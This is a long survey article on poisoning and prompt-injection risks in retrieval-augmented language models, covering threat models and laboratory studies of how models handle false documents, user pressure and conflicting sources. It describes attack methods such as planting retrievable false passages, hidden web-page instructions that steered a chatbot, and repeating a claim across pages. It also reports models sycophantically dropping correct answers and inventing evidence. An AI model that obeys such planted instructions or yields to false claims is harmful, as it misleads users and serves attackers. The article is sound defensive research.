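# Language models that answer from untrusted or user-edited sources: risks and defences in retrieval-augmented generation

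## How retrieval-augmented systems work and who can write to their sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first fetches documents, and a large language model then uses them to answer a question. Chatbots that search the web work this way, as do company assistants that answer from internal files. The method helps keep answers current and ties them to text that readers can check. But anyone who can change the documents has some influence over the answers, and a good part of the web is open to edits from almost anyone.

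Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, coined the name for systems that combine two kinds of memory. One is parametric knowledge, which the model learned in training and can state without looking anything up. The other is the corpus, the collection of documents that the system searches. Their corpus was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. The system uses both memories when it answers, so on Natural Questions, a standard question set, it still answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

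Updating a model's parametric knowledge requires more training, while updating the corpus only requires changing a document. Lewis and colleagues rightly presented this as a strength, since they could update their system by swapping in a different index. But it also creates a security problem, because anyone who can edit the documents may be able to change the system's answers.

### From question to answer

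Take the question "Who is the chief executive of OpenAI?" Before anyone asks it, the system has converted every document into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly captures what the text is about. When the question arrives, the retriever, the component that scores documents against the question, converts it too and returns the documents whose vectors lie nearest. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write this step as follows, give or take some notation:

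R(q, D) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(dᵢ)) : i = 1, …, N }

Here q is the question and D is the corpus of N documents, d₁ to d_N. The encoder E turns text into a vector. σ is a similarity function, often the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. Topₖ keeps the k documents with the highest scores, and R(q, D) is the resulting set. A passage about OpenAI and its chief executive will score high here whether or not it names the right person.

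Some systems add a reranker, a slower but more accurate model that reorders the k₁ documents the retriever returns and passes on a smaller number, k₂. Because the reranker processes few documents, it can compare them with one another as well as with the question.

The generator, the language model that writes the answer, comes last:

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

F is the generator, y is the answer, and P is the instruction prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on how to respond. If the system uses a reranker, its shorter list replaces R(q, D). The generator usually receives its three inputs as one continuous text, in which the instructions, the documents and the question follow one another.

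The original design combined passages a little differently. For each retrieved passage d, the generator worked out how probable an answer was given that passage, and the system then took a weighted sum:

p(y | q) ≈ Σ p(d | q) · p(y | q, d)

The sum runs over the top k passages, and the weight p(d | q) comes from the retriever's similarity score, so a passage counts for more when it resembles the question more closely. Neither this formula nor the simpler one above includes a term for whether the passage's author is likely to be right.

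Answer engines, which search the web and write an answer with citations, add a step before retrieval. As Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) describe in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, a language model first rewrites the user's question as several search queries. A search engine then returns its top pages for each query, and the generator writes from summaries of those pages. The paper distinguishes these products from systems whose developers chose a fixed corpus. A false document in a curated corpus is an intrusion, but the open web always contains false documents, so answer engines need to avoid using them.

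### Who can change the documents

Mochizuki and Noguchi grade publishers by their "content-injection barrier", which is how hard it is to get a sentence in front of the model through them. The barrier is low for platforms and self-owned sites, medium for news media and companies with editors, and high for universities and government bodies. The low category is too broad for analysing attacks, because what a stranger can do varies among the sources in it.

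Much of it is user-generated content (UGC), pages that ordinary users can write or edit. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, separate open-edit pages from append-only ones. On Wikipedia, which is open-edit, a stranger can rewrite the sentence that states a fact, removing the correct version unless another editor restores it. On Reddit, which is append-only, a stranger can add a comment but cannot change what others wrote, so the false text has to compete with the rest of the thread.

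People control all the text on their own websites, but a new site has no audience, and its pages still have to rank in search. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is hard enough to support a search-optimization industry worth more than $80 billion a year. One shortcut, described by the trade outlet SC Media, is to buy a lapsed domain that an AI tool still reads from. Attackers can also imitate legitimate media. Mochizuki and Noguchi cite the "Doppelganger" influence operation, which built more than 700 fake news sites with copied designs.

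Outsiders cannot normally write to shared company files, but many insiders can, and the search software may not take account of who wrote what. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that a retrieval library such as FAISS, which stores and searches vectors, does not track document ownership or write permissions. The surrounding system has to handle both. Text from outside also gets in through ordinary routes, especially e-mail.

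Users also supply text when they upload files or paste into the chat, and often they did not write that text themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) mentions an exploit in which a website secretly added text to whatever a visitor copied from it, so that the visitor pasted the attack into the chatbot.

Users also assert things themselves, and models do not treat an assertion quite like a document. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured how much weight a model's initial leaning keeps once someone supplies a candidate answer. A reasoner following Bayes' rule would keep a weight of 1. On arithmetic problems, all nine models kept between 0.20 and 0.65, and they kept more when the number came in a user's sentence than when the same number came from a tool. It is not clear that this pattern carries over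 to facts about the world.

### What a poisoned document has to do

A poisoned document, d*, is one that an attacker wrote or edited so that a system retrieving it gives the answer the attacker wants, a*. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions that d* must meet.

The retrieval condition is that d* ranks in the top k for the question, that is, d* ∈ R(q, D ∪ {d*}). Otherwise the generator never receives d*, so d* cannot affect the answer. The generation condition is that d*, once retrieved, influences the generator's answer. Zou and colleagues formalise this as F(q, {d*}, P) = a*, meaning that the generator answers a* when d* is the only document it receives. They reason that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside other documents.

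That last step is a heuristic, so a text can pass when tested alone and still fail to determine the answer when four legitimate passages are retrieved with it. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) uses a more realistic criterion, in which the attacker's document must rank in the top k against correct documents and then dominate the generator's output.

An attacker's text must be similar enough to the question to be retrieved, and it must also lead the generator to the attacker's answer. These two conditions can conflict. A document that only repeats the question is about as similar to it as a text can be, but it gives the generator no answer to copy. A vivid false story may be persuasive but never be retrieved. Pasted snippets and uploaded files only have to meet the second condition, because the user has already given them to the system.

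For live web pages, Zhang and colleagues treat retrieval as a matter of chance, because an agent's searches vary from run to run. They call it exposure when a poisoned page comes back from the search and its altered text reaches the model. They saw no case in which the attacker's chosen name appeared in a report without exposure, so the probabilities multiply:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention | exposure]

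If a page with false text is retrieved in half of all runs and misleads the model in 40% of those, the attack works 20% of the time. An experiment that puts the text directly into the prompt would measure 40%, which is accurate for that setup but higher than the rate users would experience. Both figures apply only if the attacker already has permission to write to the source.

### False claims, promotions and embedded instructions

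Three different failures can follow, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest failure is repeating a false claim. Zou and colleagues use the example of a system that names Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive. Other documents probably state the correct answer, and the model may know it from training. The model then faces a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between retrieved text and what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge) or between two retrieved texts, so it has at least some information that contradicts the false claim.

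Promotion is harder to catch. The attacker wants the answer to recommend a particular product or supplement, or to give out a particular customer-service number. Zhang and colleagues count such an attack as successful when the report cites the poisoned source and mentions the chosen name, and their attacker does not aim to degrade the rest of the report. A question such as "Which restaurant is best?" has no single right answer for the model to have learned, and recommending a restaurant it has never encountered does not contradict anything it has learned. Attackers also have an obvious commercial motive, and there is no clear line between this kind of promotion and ordinary marketing.

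The third failure is obeying an embedded instruction. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that hide instructions in text a system is likely to retrieve. The model then follows these instructions as if its user or operator had given them. This happens because the generator receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's web page in the same long run of text described earlier, so retrieval, in their words, "blurs the line between data and instructions." They found that instructions written invisibly on a web page could steer the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser. Attackers can also instruct the model to hide a source, search for evidence that supports a falsehood, or persuade the user to reveal private data.

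Planting a false statement in a source is different from prompt injection, which plants an instruction. A filter that looks for commands may catch an injected instruction, but it will miss a false statement such as "Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI" because that contains no command. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that detecting prompt injection does not by itself prevent the poisoning of a corpus.

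### Describing the attacker

Security researchers set out their assumptions about an attacker in advance, in a threat model. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, groups these assumptions under three headings: the attacker's goal, knowledge, and capabilities and access. For RAG, the most important kind of access is write access to the sources.

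In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the questions and the wrong answers beforehand. Researchers usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. Broader attacks aim at any future question about a topic, or just at making the system less reliable. Xu and colleagues also count attacks that make a system refuse to answer and attacks that extract private documents from it. In their survey, 31 of the 64 attack papers deal with broad targets, compared with only 2 of the 56 defence papers.

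Knowledge runs from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the internal parameters of a component, typically the retriever, and can compute which words will push a document up the ranking. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, since many systems use retrievers that anyone can download; Zou and colleagues give ChatRTX, a product of the chipmaker NVIDIA, as an example. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters. Beyond that the word is slippery. Tran and colleagues use it for someone who can send queries to a component and watch what comes out, while other authors rule even that out. *InceptionRAG* (2026) and *ToxicRAG* (2026) both describe black-box attacks and do not mean the same thing:

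| Study | What the attacker may consult | What the attacker may write |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, black-box setting | Neither the retriever nor the generator | A few new texts per question |
| *InceptionRAG* | The generator, through its public interface | A small number of new documents |
| *ToxicRAG* | No outputs of the target system; a separate model helps write the text | One new document per question |
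| Zhang and colleagues | The search engine that the agent uses | Additions or edits to existing public pages |

Two success rates under the label "black-box" are therefore not comparable until one has checked the small print.

The assumption that attackers have write access gets the least scrutiny. Of the 64 attack papers, 42 cover attacks on the documents before retrieval, and most work of this kind simply assumes the attacker can insert documents. *ToxicRAG* leaves open whether any particular deployment would allow this. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption often unrealistic for private or curated collections. It is easier to defend for Wikipedia, for which Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of documents.

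### The same failure without an attacker

The retriever scores documents by their resemblance to the question, and the generator writes from the documents it gets. Neither formula accounts for intent, so a document that is wrong by accident is processed the same way as a planted one.

In the best-known case, Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after surfacing an 11-year-old joke comment on Reddit, as Zhang and colleagues recount. The commenter was not attacking anything, and AI Overviews did not yet exist. But the comment met both conditions because it was close to the question and gave the generator a definite answer. Readers of the thread could recognise the joke from its tone and the surrounding replies, but a passage taken out of a thread can lose both.

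Outdated text is probably a far more common problem than malicious text. A system still using the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia would name the officeholders of that month, each with an accurate citation. Systems can repeat honest mistakes in the same way, and those mistakes can spread. Greshake and colleagues noted early cases of search chatbots citing each other's errors with no adversary involved.

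A defence that checks for signs of manipulation, such as odd wording or hidden commands, will let through the joke and the stale page, because neither has been tampered with. Stopping them requires judging whether the source is reliable or whether other sources agree.

### What each kind of study can answer

An attacker has to get write access to a source, get the false text retrieved, and get it to change the model's answer. Most experiments test only part of this process. Laboratory tests that give a model false text directly can measure how often the text changes the model's answer and under what conditions, but not how often the model would encounter such text. Attacks on a closed collection test both retrieval and the effect on the answer, but assume the attacker already has write access. Researchers can also simulate edits to live pages by altering a search result before it reaches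 the system, without changing the page itself. These simulations can estimate exposure under real search rankings.

Measurements of deployed answer engines show which publishers they cite, and therefore how much of the cited material strangers can write. Mochizuki and Noguchi state that these measurements show where an attack could enter, not whether it would succeed. Reported incidents show that a failure has happened outside the laboratory, but rarely how often. Tests of defences show how much a safeguard lowers the success rate of the attacks its designers tried, which may not include attacks devised later by people who have read about the safeguard. Mathematical guarantees cover those attacks too, whatever their wording, as long as the number of poisoned documents stays below a stated limit.

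## Laboratory tests: what a model does when the text it is given is false

Suppose a company replaces its chief executive after a model's training has ended. The training data contains the old name and a news article gives the new one, so the model should follow the article. Now suppose instead that the article is fake and the old name is still correct. The two cases look much alike to the model because in both the article contradicts the training data. Always following the article would make the model repeat any false text someone had put there, but it would get no benefit from retrieval if it always answered from its training.

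Most laboratory tests of this knowledge conflict put the false text straight into the prompt, so their rates take exposure for granted.

### Why no fixed rule works

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, worked out what it costs to settle on one rule in advance. In their model a system scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Let π be the share of documents in a given deployment whose answer is right. A rule that takes no account of π then has the average score

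S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

where S(1) is its score when the document is right and S(0) its score when the document is wrong. On a graph this is a straight line.

Suppose, using numbers close to their measurements, that a system scores 0.70 with right documents and −0.65 with wrong ones, while a model that ignores documents and answers from memory scores about −0.01. The first system does better only if more than 47% of the documents are right, so the operator should prefer the documents above that point and memory below it.

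The GRACE benchmark keeps the question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it. In tests with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the supplied facts scored 64 to 72 points per hundred questions when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Two methods that began from the model's memory avoided most of that loss, but scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were right.

How strongly a document disagrees with the model's memory does not show which of them is wrong. AdaCAD, an existing method, pushes the answer further towards the document the more the document changes the model's word probabilities. In 267 cases where Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly from memory but was then given false facts, it answered wrongly 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% without it.

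Pham Van and Tran instead had the model write notes on what it knew about the supplied facts before it answered, estimated how reliable each note was, and let the operator set π. With π at its true value, their system beat the best existing method by up to 26 points and never did significantly worse. But an operator has to guess π, and an attacker who poisons the documents on one question lowers π for that question while hardly changing the overall share.

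### What recent commercial models do with a false document

Older experiments disagreed about how readily models accept a false passage. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped the correct name in a passage for a wrong one, and models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to how the passages were written. When only the name is swapped, every other detail still fits the original person, so the passage itself contains evidence that the name is wrong. ClashEval, a benchmark from 2024, found that models are more likely to adopt a passage's answer when they are unsure of their own.

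By default, newer models almost always accept a false statement in their prompt. Jeripity Venkata took 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put one false sentence before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%, but being able to answer correctly seems to have helped very little. When the prompt also included GPT-5.5's earlier answer, the model adopted the false one on 98.2% of the questions it had got right and 98.3% of those it had got wrong.

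The models may have followed the false sentence because they treated the task as a reading exercise, which is reasonable given that the sentence arrived in the user's own message, with no source attached, and was followed by a question about it. A test with different instructions supports this explanation. On 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge instead. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%, while Llama 4 Maverick still followed it 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. The commercial models can therefore resist false text, but they do not do so by default. The instruction is not much use as a safeguard, because telling a model to disregard its documents in effect switches retrieval off.

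Having the model answer in an earlier turn, before it was shown the false sentence, had a smaller effect. GPT-5.5 switched its answer 84.0% of the time and Claude 85.1%. On questions about the best-known subjects, those rates fell to about 71%.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, ruled out ignorance as an explanation for wrong answers by keeping only the 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each question, they generated a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer, written as a social-media post, an encyclopedia article or a scientific paper.

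In a multiple-choice version, most responses gave the document's answer, although the GPT and Claude models kept to their own knowledge more often than the rest. Only about a third of responses alerted the user to the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models (Qwen and DeepSeek, whose parameters anyone can download) flagged it much more often in their reasoning than in their answers, and many chat interfaces hide the reasoning by default.

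The team also placed the documents inside realistic requests, from updating a personal blog to drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Sonnet 5 refused more often. Plausibility strongly affected all five models. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible, which are the kind an attacker will write. The models themselves rated plausibility, so an expert might rank the documents differently.

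Neither experiment included a search. A real system would also give the generator several other passages, some of which might contradict the false one. All of these models now have successors.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, did use retrieved passages, though with three much smaller models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The study tested whether a model that is allowed to decline will do so when its evidence is bad. For each question, Setiawan prepared several sets of five passages. One set contained the right answer. Another contained passages that the retriever had ranked highly but that lacked the answer. In the misleading set, four passages lacked the answer and the fifth was a genuine passage with the correct name, date or number replaced. For example, an altered passage about the singer Tami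 Lynn credited her song to Anne Archer and still read smoothly.

Models explicitly instructed to abstain answered at most 1% of questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when the misleading passage was present. Asking them to reason step by step about the evidence lowered this only to 37.8%. Across the five policies Setiawan tried, the models gave 2,350 answers under misleading context. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted entity, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct.

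The instruction is to check whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. It fails because a passage with a false name in it still contains enough.

The 4.3% figure needs careful interpretation because the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly without any passages, so in most cases they had no better answer to give. The prompts for the basic policies also included an instruction to answer only from the supplied context. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small models cannot tell bad evidence from good, but weaker evidence that they abandon what they know when a document contradicts it.

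One policy compared the answer from the passages with the model's answer from memory and abstained if the two conflicted. It cut answers under misleading context to 13.3%. But when all the passages were sound, it answered only 33.4% of questions, down from 79.3%, a drop few operators would accept.

### True text about the wrong year

A document can mislead without containing anything false. If someone asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 and the system retrieves the figure for 2016, the passage is accurate but the answer will be wrong. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, built 959 multiple-choice questions to compare this kind of error with falsehood. Each question came with a true statement about a different time, place or entity and a false statement that gave the same wrong answer for the one asked about. They tested six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion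 parameters and counted only the questions that each model had answered correctly without any text.

The true but out-of-scope statement led models to the wrong answer on 29.26% of these questions, and the false one did so on 75.38%. OLMo-2-13B raises the first average because the out-of-scope statement misled it 72.79% of the time, compared with an average of 20.55% for the other five models. Some of the answers that models seemed to know were also lucky guesses. When the team required a correct answer under three different orderings of the options, on a 200-question subset, the two rates fell to 17.55% and 57.93%.

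Adding the correct statement almost eliminated the out-of-scope errors, which fell to 0.91%. It helped less against the false statement, where the error rate was still 21.01%. Models chose the wrong answer 3.91% of the time when the correct statement came first and 38.10% when the false one did. Retrieval systems often list passages by rank, so a poisoned document that reaches the top may gain a further advantage from its position.

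When asked separately whether the out-of-scope statement applied to the question, the models correctly said it did not 62.42% of the time. Even where they rejected it, they still chose its answer on 20.34% of questions. Instructing them to use only applicable text reduced the errors caused by out-of-scope text from 29.26% to 15.06%, but mostly because the models stopped answering. Correct answers fell from 56.84% to 6.99%.

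### False rules taught by example

Some false context demonstrates a method instead of stating a fact. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FakeContext-Bench, a set of 3,500 such problems in seven subjects from physics to history. Each prompt presents a false theory and several worked examples that follow it, then asks a question about the real world. The benchmark does not test retrieved passages.

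In one problem, the writer claims that the average net force on an object equals its mass times its final velocity, divided by time. Three examples apply this formula consistently. The question then asks for the actual force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The false formula gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons. The correct formula uses the change in velocity and gives 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons.

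The main measure, the Reality Rate, is the share of real-world answers among those that match either the real or the false rule. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.08%, the highest of the six leading models tested, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.56%. Larger models did no better among the Qwen3 base models, which have had no further training as assistants. From the smallest model to the one with 14 billion parameters, the Reality Rate fell from 27.58% to 24.12% while the score on ordinary learning from examples rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, so the larger models were better at picking up patterns, including false ones.

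Li and colleagues propose a training method, Jurisdiction In-Context Learning (J-ICL), that teaches a model to judge whether a rule applies. In some training prompts the examples follow a valid rule and the model should use it. In others they follow a private or hypothetical rule, the wording gives this away, and the correct answer ignores the examples. The training objective combines three averages:

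L = (1 − a − b) · L₊ + a · L₊₋ + b · L₋₋

L₊ is the error on ordinary prompts with valid rules. L₊₋ is the error on matched pairs, in which the same question follows a valid rule once and an invalid rule once. L₋₋ is the error on pairs with two different invalid presentations of the same question. The weights a and b change during training. The model is trained only on the final answer, with no label marking the rule as valid or invalid.

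The table compares the resulting Reality Rates, in per cent, with those of two older methods, MetaICL and Symbol Tuning, which train models to follow examples more closely.

| Model | Before tuning | MetaICL | Symbol Tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.66 | 22.89 | 26.40 | 27.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.51 | 24.26 | 9.77 | 33.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.12 | 22.32 | 8.30 | 36.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.50 | 4.28 | 20.25 | 43.33 |

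J-ICL also improved ordinary learning from examples on all four models, so the gain does not come from simply ignoring context. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also does not seem to react merely to words such as "private". When the team called a rule private but stated that it applied, 96.77% of the model's answers were the same as when they called it official. However, the smallest model got no better at resisting false rules, and even in the best result, more than half of the scored answers followed the false rule. It is not yet known whether the training carries over to a poisoned web page.

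### When the person asking is mistaken

False text also comes from users. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims into queries at five levels of insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations that supports the claim. The models answered without retrieval. Models that reason before answering were 2 to 11% more accurate than the same models without reasoning, but they left 26 to 42% of false claims unchallenged. At the most insistent level, this rose to 37 to 70%. Part of that increase is presumably due to models following the user's request for a one-sided article, but such an article could still mislead its readers. In a sample of 240 failures, about 12% contained invented evidence.

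Asking a model to check the premise first does not help much. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B rated the soundness of real questions from Reddit. Its average score was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with false premises.

A related failure is sycophancy, which *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines as a change of answer caused by the user stating a belief. A test has to compare answers with and without the stated belief, because a model that agrees with the user might have given the same answer anyway. Training can encourage sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew one model update and blamed the update's sycophancy partly on giving too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings.

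Here too, models are more easily swayed when they are uncertain. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that, with reasoning switched on, 56.1% of the answers Qwen had been uncertain about became errors matching the user's belief when the user stated a wrong one. The figure for Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, was 39.8%.

Disputing a model's correct answer can mislead it just as effectively. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an earlier test on medical and mathematical questions, in which models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) applied more pressure to eight small models that run on a personal computer. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, then contradicted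 it over up to four turns, ending with an appeal to authority. The models adopted the false answer in 52 to 96% of cases. The wording of the challenges accounts for some of this, since twelve other phrasings lowered the rate by 13 to 29 percentage points on average in single-turn comparisons on three of the models.

The model could often still produce the correct answer. In 46 conversations where Llama 3.2 3B had given in, it answered correctly 16 times with the full history and 42 times when the history held only the original question and a neutral reply. This suggests asking again in a fresh conversation, and Dutta and colleagues tried a version of that remedy on two models. Persistent false answers fell from 2 in 200 to none, but in a separate test where the user's correction was true, correct answers fell from 163 in 200 to none. The fresh conversation removed true corrections along with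 false ones, and retrieval presents the same dilemma.

Sycophancy may be the same behaviour as following a false document. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models shift towards a claim in the prompt whether or not the user says they believe it. When a supposedly reliable source contradicted the user, the models agreed with the source more often than with the user. If the two behaviours are the same, training a model to disagree with its user when the user is wrong will not necessarily make it less likely to accept a false claim from a web page.

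### Loaded questions and what they retrieve

In a retrieval system, a false premise in a question can cause errors at two stages. The retriever looks for text that resembles the question, so someone who asks why an ineffective treatment works may get pages that explain why it works. The generator may then accept the premise, with those pages appearing to be independent support for it.

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, tested the generator separately from retrieval, using health questions. They worded each question neutrally, in line with the medical evidence or against it, and paired it with helpful, harmful or deliberately deceptive documents. Deceptive documents substantially reduced the models' agreement with the medical evidence, but less so when helpful documents were also present. Because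 the researchers chose the documents, the study could not show whether a loaded question would keep helpful ones from being retrieved.

The closest evidence on how a loaded question affects retrieval comes from automated fact-checking. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), a system wrote an imaginary fact-check of each of 500 claims and searched for real documents similar to it. Slanting the imaginary fact-check for or against the claim considerably changed which documents the system retrieved, and in one condition roughly half of them appeared in no other condition. The final verdicts changed only modestly. A user's loaded question is usually much shorter than these generated fact-checks, so it could affect the search less or more than they did.

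## Laboratory tests: which source a model believes when documents disagree

When retrieved passages contradict one another and the model learned nothing about the subject in training, it has to choose between them on other grounds, such as who published each passage or how many passages agree.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of the source by using fictional entities, so that no model could have learned the right answers in training. They took 373 of these entities, including people, buildings and organisations, and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. In one pair, two tables about a small-business owner called Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth. Without source names, models chose the altered details about as often as the originals.

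The sources were also fictional, and each was a government office, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user with a random handle. The team then asked 13 open-weight models a multiple-choice question about the disputed detail. The models came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

### The source preference score

Many models lean towards the first or the second table whatever it contains. To separate this habit from the effect of the source, Schuster and colleagues asked each question both without and with source names and took the difference:

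SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

C is the prompt with two unlabelled tables, and C′ is the same prompt with a source named above each table. P(A | …) is the probability the model gives to table A's answer, scaled so that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. A positive score means that naming the sources raised the probability of table A's answer.

Suppose a model gives A's answer a probability of 55% when the tables have no labels, and 75% when the labels name a civil registry as A's source and a social media user as B's. The score is +20 percentage points. With the tables in the opposite order, the probability of the same answer might rise from 35% to 49%, a score of +14, which makes the average +17. The researchers averaged over both orders and all the pairs to get a model's overall preference for one kind of source over another.

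The score measures how far the source names move the answer, not which answer ends up ahead. In the second ordering, the registry's answer gained 14 points but was still behind, 49% to 51%.

### Government first, individuals last

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one labelled as having no source. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked government and newspapers above private people and social media users. Combining the models' rankings with a voting procedure put government first, newspapers second, and the two kinds of individual last. This order stayed the same when the team reworded the instructions or changed the answer labels.

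Models also leaned towards newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. The effect vanished when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, so the models were not just responding to big numbers. But the figures were only text in the prompt, and someone who controls a page can put a false figure on it. Kawada and Kellis likewise found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing in the conversation confirms the claim.

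When two equally plausible tables disagree about when Sarah Kim was born, declining to answer would often be sensible. Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, but seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%, with or without source names. Only two models, both from the Qwen family, ever gave it more than 50%.

Trusting a civil registry over an anonymous account is reasonable and easy. Telling a reliable news site from an unreliable one is harder, and models do it poorly. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They told each model that one of 132 real news sites had given a particular figure, and measured how far the model moved its answer. Models moved their answers only slightly further for reliable sites than for unreliable ones.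 A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true figures but no better at favouring reliable sites.

The two studies are compatible because one compared broad kinds of source and the other compared news sites with one another. Together they suggest that models give less weight to a lone anonymous account, but may not do the same with a fake newspaper.

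### Two copies outweigh a government source

Schuster and colleagues next tried three ways of giving the social media side more support against a single government table. The table below shows the average effect of each on the score, in percentage points.

| Tables with the social media claim | Accounts named | Average change in score | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Two different accounts | 33.90 | Social media |
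| One | Two different accounts | 6.17 | Government |
| Two | The same account twice | 30.04 | Social media |

Naming two accounts above a single table did not reverse the models' preference for government sources, but showing the table twice did, even though both copies came from the same account. When the claim already appeared twice, attributing it to a second account added only about 4 points. Models also preferred repeated copies with no source to a single table with a named source. Similarly, people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

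Copies are also likely to reach the model together, because the retriever gives near-identical passages near-identical scores, so they can fill several of the top places. An attacker who cannot get a claim into a trusted outlet might be as successful by posting it on several pages.

News organisations routinely copy one another for honest reasons. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) sampled 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. Most copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection and therefore many matching articles.

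They also tested how copies affect belief when no other text contradicts the claim. Four models judged false statements about invented people, each supported by one or more reports from invented outlets. With one report, Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of the statements and phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 21%. With three identical reports from different outlets, these rates rose to 71% and 90%. Both models accepted fewer statements with ten copies than with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report.

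Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the statements after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference that was not statistically significant. But it accepted every statement when the three reports were worded differently. A language model can reword a report in seconds, so resistance to exact copies may offer little protection. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the GroupQA benchmark, in which paraphrased repetition could persuade models more than distinct documents. It also found a related error in medicine: models gave too much weight to multiple publications from the same clinical trial.

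The evidence on repetition by one source is less consistent. In Metales and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 3B accepted none of the false statements when all three copies came from the same outlet. Yet it was one of the 13 models that Schuster and colleagues swayed by repeating one account. The tasks may explain the difference, since the model judged whether a single claim was true in the first test and chose between two versions in the second.

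### Warnings, deduplication and retraining

Warning the model helps a little. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and to disregard repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources.

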